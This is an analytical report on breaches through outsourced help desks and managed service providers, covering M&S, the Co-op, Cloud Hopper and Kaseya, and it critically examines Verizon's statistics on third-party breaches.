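Norman estimated the loss of profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Armstrong (2026) reports in *M&S to face shareholder grilling over cyber attack recovery* that the company later recorded a £131 million hit for the year to March 2026, and that its profit fell 29% to £365 million. The £300 million and £131 million figures may not measure the same thing, so the lower one does not prove that Norman exaggerated. Armstrong also writes that the attack shut the website for 12 weeks. That seems too long, because Norman told MPs on July 8, less than 12 weeks after M&S found the intruders, that online sales were running again.

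At the Co-op, a member-owned food retailer, the caller impersonated an employee and successfully answered several security questions. Rob Elsey, the Co-op's technology chief, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the call came on April 25, about an hour before the intruders began to misuse the account. The Co-op's systems flagged the misuse within minutes. Staff spent the next day locking accounts and had cut off remote access by Sunday. The following Thursday, they found and blocked software inside the network that was trying to contact the attackers' website, probably to fetch ransomware.

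The Co-op rebuilt about 40 key pieces of equipment and restored service after roughly two weeks. Its shops, payments and online sales kept running because they were on separate parts of the network. The attackers copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. The Co-op did not pay a ransom or communicate with them. TechRadar's *M&S drops TCS IT service desk contract* gives one estimate of the two attacks' combined cost, £270 million to £440 million.

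The Co-op's experience suggests that following the procedure, the apparent lesson of Clorox, is not always enough. By Elsey's account, the desk asked its questions and the impostor answered them correctly. The Co-op did better than M&S partly because it noticed the intruders sooner and had divided its network more thoroughly, defences that help after the desk has been deceived. The reset itself apparently raised no alarm, and an automatic message to the employee's manager or existing phone might have saved some of that hour.

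### What Tata Consultancy Services denies

Press reports soon linked M&S's unnamed third party to Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian company that had run the M&S help desk for about ten years. M&S confirmed that the contract ended in July 2025, according to teiss' *M&S ends IT service desk contract with Tata Consultancy Services*. TCS therefore seems to have still held the contract when the intruders got in.

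The end of the contract is weak evidence that TCS was to blame. M&S had invited bids in January, three months before the attack, and it still uses TCS for other work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tata Consultancy Services Refutes Losing M&S Contract After Cyber-Attack* reports TCS's claim that M&S chose other suppliers "much prior to the cyber incident". M&S says it "instructed a new provider this summer". Both statements can be true if M&S made its choice months before signing, but neither company has published the dates.

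TCS investigated itself and said that the vulnerabilities behind the attack did not come from its networks or systems. In a letter to MPs, it reported "no indicators of compromise within the TCS network". That statement would still be accurate if an agent at TCS had believed a false caller and reset a login on M&S's systems, because the intruder would have entered M&S without touching TCS's network. An earlier TCS statement, described by Computer Weekly, went further and denied that anyone had compromised TCS's users, but a caller can deceive an agent without compromising the agent's own account.

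The BBC reported that the attackers sent M&S a ransom email from an account that apparently belonged to a TCS employee. MPs cited this when they wrote to TCS in September 2025, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter to Tata Consultancy Services relating to cyber attacks* (2025). A ransom demand normally comes after the break-in, and Norman said this one did, although the summary says the email triggered the attack. If the BBC's report is right, the intruders controlled the account by the time they made the demand, but they could have taken it over after getting in some other way.

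MPs also asked about TCS's work for the Co-op and for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which attackers hit in August 2025. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont claims that TCS used the same help desk for multiple clients, according to a news report that Kalkine reposted. An attacker who learned how such a desk worked could use that knowledge against several companies. But TCS has 211 British clients, so any large run of attacks would hit some of them even if TCS played no part in the breaches.

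### Arrests, pleas and sentences to the end of 2026

The convictions so far provide less evidence about help desks than the headlines suggest. In the United States, prosecutors charged five men in November 2024 over a campaign of fraudulent text messages. In the summer of 2022, the messages tricked employees at hundreds of companies into giving up their logins and led to break-ins at more than 130 organisations, according to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026). The men used the stolen information to find and rob owners of cryptocurrency.

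All five have received prison sentences. Noah Urban of Florida got ten years in August 2025. *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Ahmed Elbadawy of Texas pleaded guilty in September 2026, when prosecutors sought about $17.6 million of his virtual currency along with cars, jewellery and designer bags. Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo got 45 months each, and Joel Evans got two years. On November 17, 2026, a judge gave Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old Scot, six years. Martin lists the attack on MGM among the charges against the five, but Krebs describes Buchanan's plea as covering only the 2022 text messages.

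The main British case concerns Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers hacked TfL in the late summer of 2024, when Flowers was at most 17. Police searched Flowers's home days later and found him in the middle of hacking two American healthcare companies. Jubair, 20, and Flowers, 18, pleaded guilty on June 22, 2026, the first day of a planned six-week trial. On July 16 the judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years, finding that "selfish bravado" was part of the motive, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

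The attack cost TfL £29 million. The National Crime Agency, which led the investigation with the City of London Police, describes the damage at length but not how the two men got in. Huntress, a security firm, lists TfL among the attacks that involved a call to a help desk, but its assessment is weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

Jubair also faces a US indictment over 120 intrusions, in which victims allegedly paid at least $115 million in ransoms. In July 2026 the US Justice Department announced the extradition of another teenager accused of hacking with the group (Muncaster, 2026, *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*).

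Nobody had been charged over the retail attacks by mid-July 2026, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*. A year earlier, British police had arrested four people aged 17 to 20, including Jubair and Flowers, over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and the department store Harrods.

The National Crime Agency says its action against Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted" Scattered Spider's activity, and that Microsoft's assessment supports this. The Record dates the disruption to arrests in September 2024, but that is hard to reconcile with the attacks on M&S and the Co-op seven months later, if the same group was responsible. The agency probably means the arrests of September 2025. It also warns that other criminals may keep using the name. They can keep using the method too, since it requires little more than a telephone and some research.

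### Is outsourcing the cause?

At Clorox, an outside company ran the help desk, and Caesars blamed an IT support vendor. M&S had outsourced its help desk and says a third party was involved, but it has not publicly linked the two. For MGM, the Co-op and TfL, public accounts do not establish who employed the help desk agents.

These cases cannot show that outsourced help desks are easier to deceive than in-house ones. Large companies often outsource their help desks, so many victims would have outsourced desks even if both kinds failed equally often. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that attackers favour contractors because they serve many clients, a reason unrelated to the skill of their agents. A fair comparison would need the number of fraudulent calls each kind of desk received and the share that succeeded, and nobody has published either. Researchers could estimate the share that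 succeeds by phoning support lines themselves as a test.

Companies' direct employees are deceived too. The 2022 text messages fooled employees at hundreds of companies. American prosecutors say that Jubair's associates used calls and texts to steal logins from staff at the major mobile phone companies. The FBI and CISA advisory describes deceived help desks in general and treats contracted ones as one kind of target. In-house help desk agents have very probably fallen for the same calls, though victims rarely say whether their own staff or a vendor's took them.

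Outsourcing might still make things worse, most plausibly because of distance. An agent in another country has never met the employees and cannot ask one to come to the desk with a badge. After the attack on TfL, all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person at an office, which is slow and expensive but makes it very hard for a caller to impersonate an employee. But in a company as large as M&S, which has 50,000 people on its systems, an in-house agent would not recognise most callers either.

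The Clorox complaint contains better evidence of another kind of distance, between the client that writes a procedure and the agents who apply it. If the complaint is accurate, the vendor's team leader assured Clorox in a three-word comment that the agents knew the new rules, and weekly meetings did not reveal the problem. Clorox could have checked in five minutes by phoning its help desk and asking for a reset. An in-house manager can also be wrong about what the agents do, but can more easily listen to their calls.

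Speed targets could matter because contracts for support work commonly reward short calls and problems solved at the first attempt. An agent who stops to verify a caller does worse on the measures the vendor watches. The Clorox agents helped callers readily, which fits this explanation but fits poor training equally well. None of the published accounts gives the targets at Cognizant or at any other desk in these cases, and in-house desks often have such targets too.

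Staff turnover may mean that new agents miss the training. At Clorox, about six months passed between the message about training and the first call, long enough for some agents to leave and be replaced. But nobody has published when the agents on the recordings joined, so turnover remains a guess. Cognizant's personnel records could settle the question for that desk.

A client can reduce the risk by letting the outsourced desk handle ordinary resets and leaving administrators' resets to its own staff, who would check identity in person or by video. It can also have the desk call employees back on a number already on file. Calling back would stop many impostors, whoever employs the agent, but not one who has taken over the employee's phone number with a SIM swap.

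## Managed service providers as a way into client networks, as intelligence reports and indictments trace it

An attacker who deceives a help desk agent usually gets one employee's login at a time. Breaching a managed service provider can give the attacker much more access, because the provider's administrators can install software, change settings and open files on most of the machines they manage.

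Suppose a provider has 200 clients. An intruder who steals one administrator's login may be able to reach all 200 without breaking into each one separately. Each client sees a valid login from the provider's usual address, followed by someone installing a program or copying files. The provider does both every night for updates and backups, so the client has little reason to look closely. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, compared such an intrusion to "breaking into and getting the keys from the maintenance supervisor", as quoted in Good Morning America's *US indicts alleged Chinese hackers for 'unrelenting effort' to steal tech*.

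### Cloud Hopper, from the provider to the client and back

Wray was talking about Cloud Hopper, an espionage campaign by a hacking group that security companies call APT10. PwC UK and BAE Systems, which had been helping victims since late 2016, published the first detailed account, *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017). They were almost certain that the group had been attacking several providers since 2016, and thought it had probably started in 2014.

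The intruders often got into a provider by emailing its employees a malicious attachment or a link to a fake login page. They then collected administrators' passwords and looked for jump servers, the computers that connect a provider's network to its clients' networks. Machines that accepted the same logins on both networks were especially useful. In most cases the stolen logins had administrator rights, sometimes over a client's whole network.

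The intruders chose clients that had information they wanted and entered their networks using the provider's access. They searched for files, compressed them into archives and often hid the archives in the Recycle Bin. They then copied the archives back to the provider's network and sent them out from there. A client that watched for uploads to unfamiliar addresses would have seen only a transfer to its provider.

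They also put malware on unimportant machines that administrators rarely checked, so they could return if someone removed them from the important ones. They were sometimes careless, and once spent more than an hour trying to make a machine contact their server before realising it had no internet connection.

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), an indictment of two Chinese men unsealed that December, describes much the same route. It adds that the group sometimes moved one client's data through another client's network before sending it out. The intruders could also use stolen credentials to take over computers on which they had never installed malware, and antivirus software would have had little chance of noticing these takeovers.

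### Who was entered and what they lost

The indictment does not name the companies. It describes one provider with offices in New York and clients in at least 12 countries, including a global financial institution, a biotechnology company and a mining company. Most of the public names come from *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with 30 people and hundreds of pages of internal documents, court filings and intelligence briefings.

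They identified eight providers: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation, DXC Technology and Tata Consultancy Services, the former M&S help desk vendor. The clients included the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, the travel booking company Sabre, and Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy. The trade magazine Computing, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds the providers CGI and Tieto and clients such as Rio Tinto, Philips and GlaxoSmithKline.

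Much less is known about what the hackers took. At Ericsson they searched for documents containing particular character strings. They seemed to want project schedules on one occasion and product manuals on another, though some of the manuals were already public. One person familiar with the campaign compared some of the intruders to "drunken burglars" who grabbed files at random. SKF, a Swedish manufacturer, said its investigations had not found that anyone accessed commercially sensitive information, and Huntington Ingalls was confident it had lost no data through its provider.

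Companies have an interest in saying this, but they may also be unable to tell whether it is true. According to the indictment, the group usually deleted the stolen files from the computers it had used, so investigators could not work out which files it had taken. At Ericsson, the intruders also altered logs.

The purpose seems to have been espionage. None of these accounts mentions a ransom demand or an attempt to sell the data, and the intruders stayed hidden for years, which an extortionist would have little reason to do. PwC UK and BAE Systems noted that the targets broadly matched the industries in China's Five Year Plan, though the plan covers so many industries that a match is weak evidence. A government seeking trade secrets can also wait much longer than a criminal who needs to be paid. It could be just as interested in an AI developer's model weights.

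### What the providers told their clients

Hewlett Packard, HPE's predecessor, found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012, and outside experts traced infections back to at least January 2010. Its staff tried to remove the intruders from every known foothold at once, but the intruders came back, and the cycle continued for at least five years. They repeatedly copied whole directories of credentials, enough to impersonate hundreds of employees. A presentation to executives in late 2016 showed up to 224 compromised systems, including those due to move to DXC.

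Some clients learned little about this. In 2015 investigators found at least four machines dedicated to Sabre sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former HPE employees told Stubbs and colleagues that managers had reluctantly given the company's own investigators access and warned them against telling Sabre everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. HPE replied that the security of customers' data was always its top priority. Sabre knew at least something, because it disclosed an incident that year on servers run by an unnamed third party. It said it had lost no traveller data.

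In a 2016 internal memo, HPE's lawyers told staff on another investigation not to share any information about it outside the project. The memo is stronger evidence of concealment than the former employees' recollections, but lawyers often restrict discussion of a breach, and the memo does not show that HPE misled a particular client. Computing reports that HPE gave customers the "all-clear" while the hackers were re-entering their networks. By that account, HPE was overwhelmed and failed to notice the hackers' return, rather than concealing it.

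The US government could not make providers warn their clients either. Officials alerted providers and asked them to pass the warning on, but some did not. "We can't force their hand," said Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. Okta got its vendor's report after two months, but some Cloud Hopper clients may never have received one.

### What the attribution can prove

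PwC UK and BAE Systems judged it "highly likely" that APT10 worked from China. On their scale, that means a probability of 76% to 90%, though they did not calculate these figures from data. They based the judgment partly on the group's working hours. Its operators were mostly active between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Chinese time, and it registered web addresses on a similar schedule, with a two-hour break at midday.

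Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a programmer can fake a file's time stamp. The stamps on one family of malware did not fit Chinese office hours at all, and the two companies suggested that the group was disguising itself or that a developer had written it as a side project. Either may be true, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems if stamps that don't fit Chinese hours can be explained as disguise. The companies also had other evidence, including servers and web addresses that overlapped with the group's earlier operations. They published technical details that other researchers could check, but not the victims' logs.

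Publishing the group's malware and web addresses also had a drawback. According to the indictment, the group replaced them soon after a security company listed them in April 2017.

The indictment goes further than the companies did by naming two men, their employer in Tianjin, and the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security with which they allegedly worked. But it asserts the connection to the ministry without describing the evidence. China is very unlikely to extradite the men, so prosecutors will probably never have to prove the charges.

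Britain, Australia and New Zealand publicly supported the accusation, and China denied it, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*. The allies may have had their own evidence, but these governments share intelligence closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent investigations would be.

The best-established part of the account is that the attackers reached clients through their service providers, which incident responders, prosecutors and internal documents obtained by Reuters all support. The Chinese government was probably involved, but outsiders have to trust officials who have seen evidence that the public hasn't. For a client deciding how far to trust its provider, how the attackers got in matters more than who was behind them.

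### Kaseya, July 2021

The criminals who attacked users of Kaseya's software wanted to be noticed. Kaseya, a Miami company, makes a program called VSA that providers use to manage their clients' computers remotely. VSA can install software, add users and make backups on thousands of machines from one server.

By early April 2021, a volunteer at DIVD, a Dutch group that finds and reports security flaws, had found seven flaws in Kaseya's VSA. One let attackers obtain credentials without logging in, and another let them bypass the second login factor. DIVD contacted Kaseya on April 6. *CASE*, DIVD's own account (Janssen, 2021), describes the company as prompt and cooperative. Kaseya fixed several flaws in May, and on June 26 it fixed the credentials leak in the version it hosted itself. But many providers ran VSA on their own servers, and Kaseya was still preparing a fix for them when the attack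 came on July 2, at the start of a holiday weekend.

The attackers used the flaws to bypass the login on providers' VSA servers. They then used VSA's ordinary functions to send ransomware to the clients' computers, according to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*. They hadn't altered Kaseya's code, and the clients' computers were carrying out commands from the program their provider had installed to manage them.

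Kaseya (2021) said the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers, and through them 800 to 1,500 small businesses such as dentists' offices and local restaurants. That is roughly 16 to 30 businesses for each breached customer. These businesses were downstream victims, harmed because an attacker breached a vendor they relied on. Kaseya gave these figures only three days after the attack and wanted to call the damage "greatly overstated", but its later overview gives similar ones: fewer than 60 customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses.

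DIVD had found more than 2,000 VSA servers reachable from the internet. Kaseya and DIVD told the owners to switch them off, and within 48 hours only 140 were still reachable. DIVD could warn owners quickly because it had been scanning for these servers since April. The shutdown probably protected some providers, though nobody knows how many the attackers would otherwise have reached.

The attackers reportedly demanded $70 million for a key to unlock every affected machine (Security Magazine, *Up to 1500 businesses affected by Kaseya supply chain ransomware attack*, 2021). In October 2021, Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian who worked with the ransomware group REvil. He pleaded guilty in Texas to charges covering more than 2,500 attacks, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison (US Department of Justice, *Sodinokibi/REvil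 Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*). His plea makes the criminal case over Kaseya much firmer than the one over Cloud Hopper.

### Stolen access and hijacked tools

The Cloud Hopper intruders abused the access that providers' staff had to client networks. They had to steal logins at each provider, then explore each client's network by hand. A client can make this harder by limiting which machines the provider's accounts can reach, requiring a second login factor, and asking the provider to explain any session that doesn't match a scheduled job.

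Those measures would have done little against the attack on Kaseya's users. The attackers did not need an administrator's password, and one of the flaws in VSA bypassed the second factor. VSA also needs broad rights on every machine it manages, so least privilege is hard to apply. Every provider running the vulnerable version had the same flaws, which let the attackers hit dozens of them in an afternoon. Mostly it was the provider who could take useful precautions, such as keeping the management server off the public internet. A client's best protection was a backup that the provider's tools could not reach.

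Cloud resellers can have access to client systems similar to that of the service provider staff in Cloud Hopper. A business that buys Microsoft's cloud software through a reseller may grant the reseller delegated administrator rights, which let its staff manage the business's account from their own. The rights can stay in place long after the reseller sets up the account, and the customer may have forgotten granting them. In October 2021 Microsoft warned that Nobelium, a group the US government had linked to Russian intelligence, was attacking resellers to exploit these rights. Microsoft had notified more than 140 resellers and service providers since May and believed the group had broken into as many as 14. It later introduced narrower rights that expire. Expiry shortens the time an intruder can use the rights but does not protect the customer while the reseller is legitimately at work.

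Criminals can use a provider to steal clients' data as well as to lock it. In 2025 the ransomware group Qilin published files from South Korean financial firms. The security company Bitdefender counted 28 victims and traced the campaign to a break-in at a single provider, GJTec. Small firms in one industry often hire the same specialist, so one breach can affect many competitors at once. A firm could reduce that shared risk by hiring a different provider from its competitors, but it would still depend on that provider's security.

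### A patch that a contractor missed

A provider can also expose a client by failing to do its job. On October 5, 2026, the FBI removed a contractor after a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of its employees, including some medical and psychiatric records and the street addresses of intelligence operatives. The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, said the contractor had failed to install a security patch on a platform that a third party managed.

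*FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, a Nextgov report (DiMolfetta, 2026), names Accenture in its headline, but the FBI's statement named neither the company nor the platform. *Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, a Reuters report from the day before (Winter and Satter, 2026), cites two unnamed sources who said the company was Accenture and the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software. Accenture said it was proud to support the FBI and did not answer questions about the contractor. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, separately said it had used a flaw in PeopleSoft to break into the FBI's jobs website in September.

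Google and Oracle had both warned PeopleSoft users in June. If the missing patch was the one Oracle issued then, the flaw went unpatched for about three months. Blaming one contractor suits the FBI, which could have checked whether its own website had the patch. Unlike the Cloud Hopper clients, it would not have needed to see inside the provider's network to find the weakness. Patching a large system can be slow and difficult, and nobody has explained whether the contractor forgot, postponed the work or met a technical problem.

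### Rules for providers, and the British bill

Britain's 2018 cyber security regulations cover essential services such as energy, transport and health, along with some digital services, but not managed service providers. A breach at a provider could disrupt a hospital without the provider breaking those rules. A ransomware attack on Advanced, a software company, has already disrupted the health service's 111 phone line. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the regulations to managed service providers.

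*The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) explains that the bill would place managed service providers with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover under the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. They would have to report a serious incident to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and give both full details within 72. The worst violations could bring a fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators could also impose duties on individual suppliers whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service.

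The definition of a reportable incident, which is as important as the deadline, would include events that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so, such as an intruder gaining hidden access for later use. Much of Cloud Hopper fits that description, since clients' systems kept working while the intruders copied files. Technology providers could also have to notify customers of significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A British official in Manfra's position could then cite a legal duty.

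But the duty to report starts only when somebody notices the intruder, which took Hewlett Packard at least two years. The size threshold would exempt many small providers, including some like those that used Kaseya's software to serve dentists and restaurants. M&S would probably remain outside the rules as a retailer, although a large company that managed its IT could be covered. Shelby also points out that the EU's equivalent law makes directors responsible for cyber security, while the British bill leaves this to a voluntary code.

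*UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments to the bill would let ministers restrict technology suppliers they consider risky. On November 24, 2026, the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes, normally one of the last stages before a bill becomes law. The bill had not become law by the end of the month, so British providers did not yet have the duties it would impose.

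## How many breaches begin with third parties

The most quoted figures on how often breaches involve a third party come from Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The share was 15% in the 2024 edition, 30% in the 2025 edition and 48% in the 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025.

Verizon also counts breaches in which an attacker used a flaw in software the victim had bought and no outside worker played any part, so the series doesn't show that outsourced staff now cause nearly half of all breaches.

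### What Verizon counts as a third party

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* introduced the measure and defined "third party" as broadly as its analysts could defend. They counted breaches in which attackers got in through a business partner, as at Target, or took the data from a company that stored or processed it for the victim. They also counted break-ins at a partner's premises and cases in which attackers tampered with a software maker's product before customers installed it.

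The analysts also counted breaches through flaws in a vendor's software, a choice they called "controversial". They argued that software makers may have too little incentive to prevent such flaws, and that customers could choose makers with better records. They left out software that customers had set up badly, since that is often the customer's own fault. The count still included software flaws the following year, as Verizon's Alex Pinto confirmed in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

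The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* sorts third-party breaches into three categories. In the first, the intruder uses a vendor's software to get into the victim's own systems and data. In the second, the vendor holds the data, and the intruder either breaks into the vendor or steals the client's login to the vendor's service. In the third, the intruder uses a vendor's connection or login to the client's systems. Verizon includes cases where someone tricks the vendor into handing over a login, so the calls to Clorox's help desk would fit the third category if Clorox's account is right.

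Outsourced staff matter mostly in the last category and sometimes when a vendor holds the data. But a breach at a vendor that holds data may not involve the vendor's staff. In 2024 attackers used stolen logins to take data that companies kept with Snowflake, a cloud data service. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes to the DBIR, estimates that around 165 organisations were affected. The logins belonged to the customers, but Verizon treats the thefts as third-party breaches.

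Verizon found that many of the cloud breaches publicised in 2025 resulted from a missing second login factor, credentials that nobody had replaced, or excessive permissions. Clients usually control these settings. In one set of cloud accounts, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without a second factor on a cloud infrastructure service. On Snowflake the figure was 14%, presumably because its customers had learned from the thefts.

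A single breach can also belong to two categories when attackers use one vendor's connection to reach data held by another. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used the tokens to copy those records.

The share of third-party breaches that came through outsourced staff is unknown, because Verizon's discussion of the 48% does not divide it among the three categories. The 2024 edition charted the methods used in 1,075 third-party breaches, and exploited software flaws were the most common, but the chart did not list breaches through outsourced workers separately.

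The published figures set a rough limit on the software category. In the 2026 edition, exploited flaws appeared in 32% of the breaches whose method Verizon knew. Even if all those flaws were in vendors' products, about 16% of breaches must have involved a third party in some other way. That remainder includes thefts like the ones at Snowflake, break-ins at vendors' own data stores, and stolen contractor logins. Outsourced staff might account for most of it or very little.

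Some bribed agents may not be counted in the 48%. Verizon classes employees and independent contractors as internal, but suppliers and outsourced IT support as partners. A TaskUs agent who works all day in Coinbase's software could plausibly be classed as either. The third-party categories also describe an intruder who gets in through a vendor, so they don't clearly cover a vendor's employee who sells data she can already see.

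### Why privilege misuse seemed to fall

Over the same three editions, the share of breaches that Verizon calls privilege misuse fell from 8% to 7% to 3%. Privilege misuse means deliberately using access in ways an employer or client did not intend. Together, the two series suggest that attackers have stopped relying on insiders and turned to vendors.

The number of breaches behind each percentage gives a different impression. Multiplying the shares by the total number of breaches in each edition gives these approximate counts:

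| DBIR edition | All breaches | Third-party share | Third-party breaches | Misuse share | Misuse breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 15% | 1,600 | 8% | 850 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 30% | 3,700 | 6–7% | 730–850 |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 48% | 10,900 | 3% | 766 |

The 766 is Verizon's own count. The 2025 row has a range because Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gives 6% for that year and the 2026 edition gives 7%. On either figure, the number of misuse breaches barely changed, and their share halved because the total number of breaches nearly doubled. Verizon also attributes part of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders. The series is therefore poor evidence that fewer people abuse their access.

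The count of misuse breaches is also a poor measure of bribery. Among misuse breaches with a known motive in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 60% involved convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Only 33% involved money, and that includes people who took data to a new employer. Verizon could identify the wrongdoer's type of job in 89 of the 766 cases, and the types, such as end-user, developer and manager, do not distinguish a client's employees from a vendor's.

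### Counting break-ins or counting victims

Suppose that in one year 900 companies each suffer a separate breach, and an intruder at one vendor takes the data of 100 clients. Only one of the 901 break-ins, or 0.1%, was at a vendor, but 100 of the 1,000 companies that lost data, or 10%, lost it through the vendor.

Suppose the next year is identical except that the breached vendor has 900 clients. Vendors still account for one of 901 break-ins, but now half of the victims. A journalist could truthfully report that the third-party share had risen fivefold, although attackers had again broken into only one vendor.

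Counting victims and counting break-ins are both legitimate, but comparing one kind of count with the other is misleading. A company that wants to know how other companies lost their data should count victims. A regulator deciding how many vendors to inspect would learn more from the number of break-ins.

Verizon appears to count each victim organisation separately, because it refers to the thefts through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, as many cases rather than one. Black Kite, which sells tools for monitoring vendors' security, starts its count from the vendor instead. According to Smart Industry's *Black Kite* (2026), the company counted 136 major third-party incidents in 2025, which affected 719 companies and, by its estimate, another 26,000.

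Black Kite reports an average of 5.28 downstream victims per vendor breach, the highest it has recorded. This is roughly 719 named victims divided by 136 vendor breaches. Including estimated victims raises the average to about 196. The lower average depends heavily on how many victims are named, so it could rise because attacks are getting bigger or because more victims are coming forward. The 136 breaches cannot be used to calculate a percentage of all breaches, because Black Kite counted only incidents at vendors.

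The table's count of 10,900 third-party breaches is 80 times Black Kite's count of 136 incidents, though the two cover mostly the same months. They can both be right because Black Kite counts only major attacks on vendors, and each attack once, whereas Verizon seems to count every victim and also includes companies that attackers entered through flaws in purchased software.

SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings of vendors, attributed 35.5% of 1,000 breaches in 2024 to third parties. The DBIR edition for nearly the same period gives a figure of 30%. If the 1,000 breaches were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so chance alone would probably not explain the difference. The two firms may have defined third parties differently or drawn on different breaches. The figures are also not fully independent, because SecurityScorecard contributes to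 the DBIR.

Black Kite and SecurityScorecard both benefit if companies worry about their vendors, and Verizon sells security services too. These interests are no reason to think they invented anything, but each chose its own definition of a third-party breach, and a broader definition produces a more alarming number.

Government figures don't have that commercial motive, but they measure other things. The British survey by DSIT and the Home Office estimates how many businesses noticed any breach or attack, however minor. Most American breach notices no longer describe the attack, so researchers can't tell from them whether a vendor was involved. Since May 30, 2025, Australia has required companies with a turnover of at least 3 million Australian dollars to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. Unlike the commercial counts, these reports use a fixed definition and cover a known group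 of companies, but they leave out attacks in which no ransom was paid.

### How much of the rise is real

*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for the latest edition, links the rise to businesses' heavier reliance on outside vendors. That may be right, but breach counts alone cannot establish it, and several other things changed in the same years.

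A new definition probably doesn't explain the rise. When Verizon introduced the broad measure in 2024, it also applied it to the previous year's data and got 9%, so the increase to 15% is based on the same definition. The 2026 edition presents its three categories as a reminder and mentions no change when discussing the figure. Verizon explained other changes to how it classifies breaches, such as moving remote-access equipment from one type of asset to another, so it would probably have mentioned a change to such a prominent figure.

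The mix of contributors changed in the 2024 edition, when several bodies that receive legally required breach notices joined. Their records contain many mistakes, such as letters sent to the wrong person. Breaches caused mainly by errors made up 25% of that edition, 12% of the next and 8% of the one after. A large number of errors lowers the share of every other kind of breach, so the 15% third-party share in the 2024 edition may have been artificially low. If none of the errors involved a third party, removing them from all three editions gives third-party shares of 20%, 34% and 52%. The increase is then still large, at 2.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

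A change in how Verizon gathers breaches is harder to rule out as an explanation for the increase. For the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon put more effort into collecting records in bulk from large, publicised extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs. The total rose from 12,195 breaches to 22,624. Suppose Verizon's usual sources had again supplied 12,195 breaches, 30% of them involving third parties. The third-party share of the other 10,429 would have to be 69% for the overall share to reach 48%. That is plausible for records from campaigns that often exploited a single product, so the extra collection could account for the whole increase between the last two editions.

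If it does, the 48% may be closer to the truth than the 30% was, because most of the additional victims presumably lost data. But the bulk records could also bias the sample. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because examples are easy to find. It also warns that gangs repost old breaches and make up new ones to seem more successful.

A shift towards different countries would not be enough to explain the rise from the previous year's overall share of 30%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) gives third-party shares for four regions, from 43% in North America to 74% in Latin America and the Caribbean, so no mix of those regions could average as low as 30%. The industry mix could matter more, since the shares for six industries range from 32% in healthcare to 68% in retail, but even healthcare is slightly above 30%. Neither comparison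 rules out a change in the kinds of breaches that contributors report within a region or industry.

Attacks on widely used software explain much of the increase. The flaw in MOVEit raised the 2024 figure considerably. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Verizon's report, the share of breaches involving an exploited flaw rose 14 percentage points, from 18% to 32%, while the third-party share rose 18 points. If nearly all the flaws were in vendors' products, they could account for about three quarters of the rise in the third-party share. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, which would account for about three fifths. These estimates are rough because Verizon does not calculate all the percentages on the same set of breaches.

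Scans by Verizon's partners provide separate evidence that software flaws became a bigger problem. The scans look for flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2025 the typical organisation had 16 of them to fix, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. The scans covered more than 13,000 organisations, whether or not they had suffered a breach, so they avoid the main weakness of the breach counts. They are good evidence that part of the rise is real, but outsourced support staff do not cause slow server patching and cannot fix it.

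Disclosure may also have affected the figures, in either direction. One attack on a vendor can lead to hundreds of notices from clients, each of which has a reason to point out that the intruder got in through the vendor. But vague notices obscure the vendor's role. No published figures separate these effects.

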